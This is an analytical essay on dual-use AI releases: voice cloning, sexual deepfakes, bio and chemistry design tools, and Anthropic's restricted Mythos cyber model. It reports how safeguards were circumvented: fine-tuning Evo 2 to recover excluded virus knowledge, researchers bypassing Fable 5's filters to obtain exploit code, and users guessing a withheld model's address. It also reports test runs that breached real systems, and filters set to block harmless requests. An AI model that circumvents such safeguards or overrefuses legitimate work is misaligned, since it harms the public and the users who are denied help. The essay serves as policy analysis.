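OpenAI, by contrast, withheld Voice Engine from the public when it presented the model on 29 March 2024, according to Slator's *OpenAI Cautiously Debuts Multilingual Generative Voice Engine*. The company had been developing the model, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording, since late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, from November 2023 developers could use six preset voices that professional actors had recorded for the purpose. In March 2024 a small group of trusted partners began trying custom voices. These partners had to get the speaker's informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was synthetic (AIwire, 2024). OpenAI also planned to monitor use and to watermark the audio with a hidden signal that shows where it came from. One of its aims was to persuade institutions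 to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

Criminals were evidently able to imitate voices with other developers' tools before OpenAI's announcement. A commentator at GZERO Media objected that nobody needed a trial to see the risks, since robocalls had already imitated President Biden and fraudsters had phoned parents using imitations of their children's voices. The American telecommunications regulator had banned AI voices in robocalls in February 2024, the month before the announcement.

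OpenAI's restraint probably made little difference to professional fraudsters. It may have mattered more for people who wouldn't have looked for a cloning tool but might have tried one inside a chatbot they already used, though no available count measures this effect. The restraint also had a downside, because the same technology could help translators and people who have lost their voices to illness. But OpenAI kept the option of changing its mind in either direction, which Stability AI gave up when it published the weights.

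Official fraud figures give little information about cloned voices in particular. The FBI first counted AI-related fraud in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the $20.877 billion lost across all complaints. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, leaving $261 million for all other kinds. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists cloned voices as only one of several tactics, along with fake profiles, identity documents and videos.

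The FBI warned that the total may be too low, and a victim who never realised that the voice was synthetic would have had no reason to mention AI. The FTC (2026), the American consumer protection agency, has data covering more years, but it includes impostor scams of every kind. People reported losing $3.5 billion to these scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the FTC's total doesn't separate scams that used cloned voices from those that didn't.

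Fraudsters were phoning people and pretending to be a relative in trouble long before voice cloning. Cloning makes this existing fraud easier and more convincing, and it opens it to more people, because a fraudster no longer needs a gift for mimicry to imitate a particular person.

### Fakes that harm without fooling anyone

Warnings help somewhat against cloned voices but much less against sexual images, because those images do harm even when nobody is fooled. A girl whose classmates made nude fakes of her when she was 14 said she felt the same shame and guilt as she would have over a real photograph, even though it was not her body. Everyone at her school presumably knew the images were fake, so they would have learned nothing new from even a perfect detector.

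Avoiding the danger also burdens the people at risk. bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the authorities have urged parents to keep pictures of their children off social media. The Children's Commissioner for England found that girls were posting less to protect themselves, and compared this to girls not walking home alone at night.

Police need to distinguish synthetic images from real ones because a real picture may show a child they could still rescue, and because defendants may try to pass off real photographs as AI fakes. But IWF experts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they know the victim and know that the event never took place, and hardly anyone else has that knowledge.

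### Laws against the tool

Legislators have therefore targeted the tools and the people who use them. South Korea made it a crime even to view sexual deepfakes. Britain already prohibited images of child abuse, and by October 2026 it had also made it illegal to adapt or distribute models designed to produce them.

Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to the European Union's AI Act has forbidden selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent (text quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies to systems made to produce such material and to general systems without reasonable safety measures (Law Society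 of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026).

The European Commission at first considered existing law sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. But the EU's law on online platforms applies only to platforms and search engines. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* points out that it could cover Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, but not a separate nudification app. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) traces the EU's ban to the worldwide outrage over Grok. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported on a study that estimated Grok had generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

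The Grok case supports a common argument in defence of open models, that most of the harm comes through apps and platforms that governments can regulate directly. Grok runs on its developer's servers, so the harm did not depend on open weights. A schoolboy who wants a fake nude is also more likely to use an app than to install a model, and without the app he may give up. Closing apps should therefore prevent much harm even if the weights behind some of them stay public, although an app can move to a country that allows it.

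The defence is much weaker for committed offenders. IWF analysts have seen forums ban members for trying to make abuse images with hosted tools such as Grok, because the provider's records could identify them. These offenders run open models on their own machines, so there is no provider to fine. Their share of the total harm is unknown because the published counts don't record which generator made each image.

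The EU ban also leaves unclear what developers who release open weights must do. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of adequate safeguards. A company can apply both on its own servers, but a user running the model on a home computer can turn them off. Whether a removable filter counts as a reasonable safety measure may depend on the Commission's guidelines. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that a consultation on the draft runs until 8 January 2027. A stricter rule could change what developers release next, but it would not remove copies downloaded since 2022. For those, governments have to rely on prosecuting users, and as of March 2026 AI-generated abuse images were not yet illegal in every EU country.

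## Biology and chemistry: design tools and what their authors withheld

A toxic molecule or viral genome designed on a computer harms nobody until someone makes it, whereas a fake picture can do harm as soon as it is posted. Anyone deciding whether to publish a biological or chemical design tool therefore has to judge how good its designs are and how many people could make them. In different cases since 2022, researchers have withheld a list of molecules, part of a training set, and the details of a gap in a safety check.

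### A drug-discovery program in reverse

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, held a conference that considered how drug-discovery AI might be misused. For the conference, scientists at the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals tried using their own software, MegaSyn, to design toxic molecules. MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them on predicted properties. It normally lowers a molecule's score for predicted toxicity, but the scientists changed it to raise the score instead.

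Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* in 2022 as a warning. An AI drug-discovery program had produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules. The program predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than VX.

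Those predictions may be unreliable. A search that keeps the highest-scoring molecules also keeps those whose toxicity the model has overestimated, and the model has the least relevant data for molecules unlike its training examples. Nobody made or tested any of the 40,000. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, argues that the experiment revealed a hazard regardless of how toxic particular molecules are, because it showed how easily someone can redirect such a program.

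That is right about the program, but redirecting it gives an attacker only a list of molecules predicted to be toxic. They would still need evidence that a molecule was as toxic as predicted, a way to make it, the ingredients, and the skill to handle it safely. They could also do without the list, since governments developed VX and similar agents decades ago. *A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) calls the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons unreasonable, partly because the world already has plenty of chemical weapons.

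Urbina and colleagues left out the molecules and the operational details. This hardly delayed any group with its own molecule generator, which could have made a similar list overnight, and a person with no training in chemistry couldn't have used the list anyway. The list would have helped a trained chemist who had a laboratory but no such software. The warning was just as clear without the molecules, so Urbina and colleagues lost very little by withholding them.

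### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2, a model from the American research organisation the Arc Institute, learns to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a language model learns to predict text. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Because the developers planned to release the weights openly, they left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* adds that they made sure the model would not give useful answers to queries about these pathogens.

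At first the exclusion seemed to work. Evo 2 produced only random DNA when prompted for the missing viruses, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that its predictions about human viruses were weaker too. A home user of Stable Diffusion could switch off the filter, but someone with a copy of Evo 2 has to train the model further to restore the missing knowledge. In late 2025 two teams tested how much they could recover.

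Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained Evo 2 on 110 viruses that harm people and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which falls as the model gets better at predicting each letter of a genome. Guessing among DNA's four letters gives the correct one a 25% probability, for a perplexity of 4. On the 12 unseen viruses, the probability the model typically gave to the correct letter rose from 26% to 28% (perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55). On the viruses it had trained on, it rose to 46% (perplexity 2.16), so much of what the model learned was specific to those genomes.

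The team also tested whether the model could identify which mutations help another unseen virus evade antibodies. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the retrained model would rank them correctly about 59% of the time. The original model did no better than chance, and an existing specialised tool scored 80%.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that further training quickly restored the model's performance on viruses closely related to those in the new data. Performance on more distant relatives recovered much less, and in one of the two virus families they tested it did not improve significantly. Further training also raised the correlation between the model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not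 filtered out viruses. The team reached 0.159 without retraining, by reading the model's internal activity, so excluding viruses from the original training data had partly hidden this knowledge without removing it.

A correlation of 0.164 is still weak, accounting for less than 3% of the variation in how the mutations rank. Wei and colleagues do not consider Evo 2 a real-world threat. The unfiltered model was hardly better, so there was little dangerous capability for the exclusion to remove. These tests show that determined users can partly undo data exclusion, but they don't measure how much protection it would give in a model that would otherwise be really dangerous.

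*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, 2026) reported that Lukosiute, an AI engineer and not a biologist, had used a coding agent to partly restore the excluded capability in a weekend, for about $760. Lukosiute was also helped by code that other researchers had published in the meantime, and the improvement on unseen viruses was not statistically significant. Even so, this is a direct example of agents reducing the skill people need to use published work, which the figures in *RECLAIM* only suggested.

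The three teams made different decisions about publication. Black and colleagues redacted parts of their method and kept their code private, though they would consider requests for it. Wei and colleagues reasoned that their data and code were public before they began, and that the benefits of releasing the research outweighed the potential misuse. Righetti and colleagues sent a draft to safety teams at AI companies, government institutes and biosecurity experts, and offered to delay publication by up to 90 days. They published because other public models were already better at the same tasks.

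The 90-day period, borrowed from software security, helped with only half of this problem. The agent had never refused to help, and its developer could use the time to change that, but nobody could fix the copies of Evo 2 that people had already downloaded.

Black and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out viruses may also hinder defenders by holding back vaccine design, where speed counts most in an epidemic. Defenders have still found uses for the open model. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes one, a way of searching mixed DNA samples for signs of danger. Its authors say they are keeping their own code and data private and will review each request for access.

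### Redesigned proteins and DNA orders

Scientists often order DNA from companies that make it to specification. These suppliers use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an early report by Microsoft researchers and partners, calls this step a key choke point because it is where a digital design becomes physical. Protein design tools threaten the check because they can rewrite a protein's sequence so that it looks unfamiliar, but the protein still does the same thing if the design succeeds.

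In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used an open-source AI tool to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands got through undetected, according to Microsoft's summary of the study. The team then worked confidentially with DNA suppliers on patches before publishing. In a second trial, the patched systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports.

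We can't subtract one of these figures from the other because the thousands came from the whole set (2,000 would be less than 3% of it), while the 97% covers only the sequences that worried the team most. No one knows how many of the missed proteins would have worked, because they were all computer predictions.

Wittmann and colleagues published their findings but not all of their data. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) controls access to the sensitive data in tiers, with stricter conditions for more sensitive material. This has an advantage over Black and colleagues' offer of access on "reasonable request", because an outside body decides who qualifies and the authors don't have to judge each request themselves.

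Shevlane and Dafoe had doubts about publishing pathogen research partly because vaccines arrive slowly. In this case, the fix was a software update at a small number of companies, so the disclosure practices used in computer security suited it well. Whether a biological finding helps attackers or defenders more depends on which step of the attack defenders can block.

The patch protects only against orders placed with suppliers that screen, which is why Righetti and colleagues want governments to make screening mandatory. The patch also relies on a list of known dangers, and one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting dangerous proteins that do not exist yet is a significant future challenge. Integrated DNA Technologies, a supplier that took part in the study, concluded that companies need to keep testing their screening against new designs.

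DNA suppliers will have to update their screening software often. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three laboratory-design tasks, one of which was to get past DNA screening. Every agent tested beat the median human expert on all three. But suppliers can update their software whenever someone finds a new gap.

### Chatbots and novices at the laboratory bench

Design tools are most useful to people who already have a laboratory. The fear about general chatbots is that they could teach laboratory work to people who have never done it. Researchers have tested this in several controlled trials, and the results depend heavily on whether participants worked at a computer or at a bench. The table draws on a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological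 and nuclear.

| Trial | Participants | Kind of work | Result with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of benefit |
| Pilot trial, 2025 | 10 people | Laboratory | Trend toward a benefit, too few people to be sure |
| Computer-based trial, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
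| Active Site trial, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | 5.2% finished, compared with 6.6% without |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes the computer-based trial. Ten of its participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, and the other 47 had a scientific background and could program. The fourfold improvement is large, but it doesn't show what level people reached, since someone who goes from 5% of answers correct to 21% has also improved fourfold.

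*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, run at the research organisation Active Site. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The team randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots, without the chatbots' usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

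Four people in the chatbot group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. Because these numbers are so small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, ranging from chatbots cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

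There are signs that the chatbots gave a modest benefit. In the chatbot group, 69% managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they did so about six days sooner. The chatbot group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked. In a pooled analysis of the tasks, chosen after seeing the results, the team estimated the benefit at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching.

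Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that bad advice was part of the reason participants failed. Many people had taken the trial as proof that hands-on skill is the barrier. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do at a computer, and then join them at the bench. By the original count, 56 people in the chatbot group had asked for the right materials and only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

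If the same share of all 60 people who requested materials had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who identified the right pieces may also have been more careful in the lab. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Hong and colleagues had warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

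*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many older biology tests are no longer informative, and that newer models' gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought relevant to real risks. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites research in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from purchased DNA. A novice may still fail to follow accurate guidance, and developers still rely on cheaper substitutes for a laboratory trial. For example, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial before an open-weight release, with no laboratory check.

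### Materials, skill and testing

People who think AI makes new biological harms possible can point to designs that nature never produced. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* (Wong and Tee, 2026) describes research in which scientists used AI models, including Evo 2, to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues that biological models increasingly let researchers predict outcomes that once took a long series of experiments, including some on animals. If the predictions become good enough, an attacker could skip much of the slow work that used to be an obstacle.

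But only some of the designed viruses worked, and the scientists had to build and test them to find out which. *From prompts to genomes* argues that the difficult part is now getting an organism that functions, rather than writing a plausible genome. It adds that the further a design departs from known organisms, the less researchers can infer from resemblance and the more they need to test. This weakens the prediction of entirely new harms, because an attacker with a new design would face the most testing. Copying a known pathogen would take less testing, but it wouldn't be new. A virus that infects bacteria can be tested in a dish, but a dish alone can't show how a new virus would spread between people.

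Black and colleagues offer the partial reply that an attacker may accept a weapon that usually fails, whereas a company can't sell a vaccine that unreliable. The attacker could therefore test less, but each failure would still use up time and materials and risk discovery.

The argument about skill is more evenly balanced. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which a person can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgment, which takes years. They argue that the simplest route to harm needs only routine techniques. The Active Site trial supports them on single techniques, since more than half the novices without a chatbot learned to grow cells, many more than the researchers had expected. It supports them less on whole procedures, which about 6% of participants completed.

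Active Site gave its participants the laboratory, the equipment and most of the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks, work full days and use newer models. Machines may also take over some of the handwork. In three experiments by Liu and colleagues, a laboratory robot followed instructions written by an AI model and assembled DNA correctly. Such robots help people who have access to an equipped laboratory, so an attacker would still need materials and money.

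For now, people with some training probably gain the most. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Five cases from one company can't establish a pattern, but they involved scientists, whereas most published trials have recruited novices. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that many scientists think existing safeguards are enough.

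If testing is the main obstacle, experimental data may deserve more caution than designs or even models. A laboratory that publishes thousands of measurements of what makes a virus likely to cause a pandemic more dangerous has already done the testing that an attacker could not do. Data can also cost far more than the model trained on it. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 now. The measured protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. They are unsure how far this holds for dangerous capabilities, but they want controls on new datasets about viruses likely to cause pandemics.

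## Software vulnerabilities: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Shevlane and Dafoe thought disclosure helps defenders more often in software than in other fields. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided that its newest model was too good at attacking software for an ordinary release.

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what its owner never intended, such as crash a server or take control of a phone. An exploit is code that uses the mistake, and a patch is a correction to the program. Attackers and defenders both start by looking for vulnerabilities, so anything that speeds up the search helps both, but defenders have more steps to complete after finding one.

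*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision made the model better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic did not train it specifically for security work.

### From finding flaws to exploiting them

Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, report that it found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity. But Opus 4.6 could rarely turn a flaw into an attack. It produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits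 when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment.

The target was a test version without Firefox's sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer. Mozilla had also already patched the flaws in a newer release. The 181 exploits were therefore not 181 ways to break into an ordinary user's computer. But scores on other tests rose by a similar amount. The table combines the Firefox result with scores from *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

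| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 66.6% | 83.1% |
| Firefox (working exploits) | 2 | 181 |
| ExploitGym (exploiting 898 known flaws) | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitBench (exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine) | 0 | 21 |

Mythos Preview was moderately better at reproducing flaws and far better at exploiting them. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models in these tests, but ExploitBench's academic authors checked the results for their benchmark.

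Within weeks, Anthropic's researchers had used the model to find thousands of flaws that it rated as high or critical severity, including some in every major operating system and browser. The oldest had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, though Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

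The model also let people obtain exploits they could not have written themselves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. They were professional engineers, so this doesn't show what a teenager could do. But it suggests that the Goldilocks zone for software attacks now includes many ordinary programmers.

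The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version completed one of AISI's simulated attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

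### Access for chosen defenders

On 7 April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) instead announced controlled access for chosen organisations through hosted versions of the model. The launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple and Broadcom; the security and networking firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

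Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, perhaps without any commitment to safety, and it wanted defenders to fix the most important software first. It also lacked filters good enough to stop criminals from using the model for attacks if it were released to the public. Project Glasswing therefore created a defender-first window, a period when selected defenders have a capability before the public does. By the logic of Commey's formula, the value of such a window depends on how soon attackers would get the capability anyway.

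Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview but published a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety tests. Carlini and colleagues described in detail only flaws that had patches, which at the time were fewer than 1% of those the model had found. For some of the others, they published hashes, short digital fingerprints that will later let outsiders check that Anthropic had the findings in April. This partly answers a complaint from OpenAI's critics in 2019 that they could check nothing.

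Rivals learned from the announcement that a model could do this, but some of the information had already leaked. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes a draft blog post, exposed through a badly configured website, that warned of models whose attacks would "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

### Nine weeks to a public version

The access controls failed on the first day. According to The Next Web, a private group on the chat service Discord reached Mythos Preview by guessing its web address from the pattern Anthropic used for other models. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group kept using the model, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating. The public learned of the access because the group showed it to journalists, which a spy agency would not have done.

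On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company also acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need access to the best tools.

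A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first public model of this class. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) noted that it followed a model Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous to release. Fable 5 and the new Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 passes risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while selected defenders got Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards removed.

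Fable 5 came out only nine weeks after the announcement of Glasswing. From then on, the defenders' exclusive use of the hacking skills depended on whether the filters worked. These filters are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers, and Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. This caution also restricted legitimate defenders outside the partnership. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the public version as blocked from cybersecurity tasks altogether.

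On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check everyone's nationality, so it turned both models off for all users. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the order gave no details of the security concern and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

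The concern turned out to be based on a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's filters. The model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the code, including Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. This argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already allow, and it is convincing for the reported case. But it doesn't rule out someone getting more dangerous help from Fable 5, and Anthropic itself thought it was probably impossible to make filters that no one could bypass.

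The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders on 26 June, according to Fortune (2026), and lifted the remaining controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Defenders had been without Mythos 5 for two weeks, though Anthropic's other models stayed available.

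### Patches fall behind

Glasswing produced far more findings than the maintainers responsible for each program could handle. The table covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from the first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard.

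| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while the number of known patches rose by about 3 a day. That left 4,458 reported flaws with no known patch. At the same pace of patching, clearing them would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The real backlog may be somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are wrong. But the dashboard doesn't measure how many users have installed the patches.

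People slow the process down at every step. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them, and maintainers then have to understand each report and write a fix. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. According to the May update, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include patched flaws, which at the time were 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported.

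Companies that own their code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos Preview. Customers of a separate Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Open-source maintainers are known to have patched less than a third as many by November, though the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix. For much open-source software, then, the main obstacle was a shortage of time and people rather than a lack of access to the best model.

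This complicates the favourable view of software disclosure from 2020. Copying a finished patch to millions of machines is still easy, but someone has to write it first, and AI has made that step the bottleneck. Anthropic donated $4 million to address this problem, much less than the credits worth up to $100 million for a tool that finds more flaws. The company said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

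### Rivals, attackers and the value of a head start

Anthropic predicted in May and June that other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI seems to have come close sooner. By 1 July the US government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Officials evidently had similar worries about that model less than three months after the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that OpenAI's later GPT-6 Cyber scored 61% on a test of multi-step attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. The comparison is rough because the two companies' models faced different tasks.

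Anthropic's ordinary commercial models caught up too. With its safeguards removed, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% on the same test, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into a wider verification scheme with three levels of access, which qualifying security teams can apply to join. Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organisations, while the public can use the same underlying model, with filters, as Fable 5.2. The public has therefore had Anthropic models with this capability since June, but has not been free to use all of it. Open models are harder to judge, because Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report, but those tasks were easy.

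There is little public evidence of attackers using this level of capability. Neither Anthropic's updates on Glasswing nor the critical audits of them mention a criminal attack made with a Mythos-class model. This is only weakly reassuring, because a victim usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote an exploit. The clearest break-ins were accidents. In July Anthropic reported that six of the 141,006 test runs it had reviewed had got into the real systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler lists Mythos 5 among the models involved. Nobody intended an attack, so these are not harmful uses, but they show that models of this kind can break into real organisations' systems.

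The head start clearly worked for Mozilla, which fixed hundreds of flaws before a public version of such a model existed. Bobby Holley, its technology chief for Firefox, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*. Other partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but Anthropic's update doesn't include the number they fixed. Most of the flaws reported in open-source software still had no known patch in November, five months after the nine-week head start ended.

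Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare Mythos Preview to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as security experts had feared, but they now mainly help defenders. The comparison is reasonable for finding flaws but weaker for exploiting them, because a fuzzer produces only a crash, which the attacker must then turn into a working attack. Mythos Preview can often do that step itself. It can also turn a published patch into an attack, as Landolt and colleagues feared, so users who are slow to install a patch may be attacked before they do.

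### Marketing and exclusion

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also objected that almost none of the vulnerabilities had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Schneier may be right that the model's lead in finding flaws was exaggerated, since Opus 4.6 also did well on CyberGym. But the larger change was in developing exploits, and the outside evidence supports Anthropic on that point.

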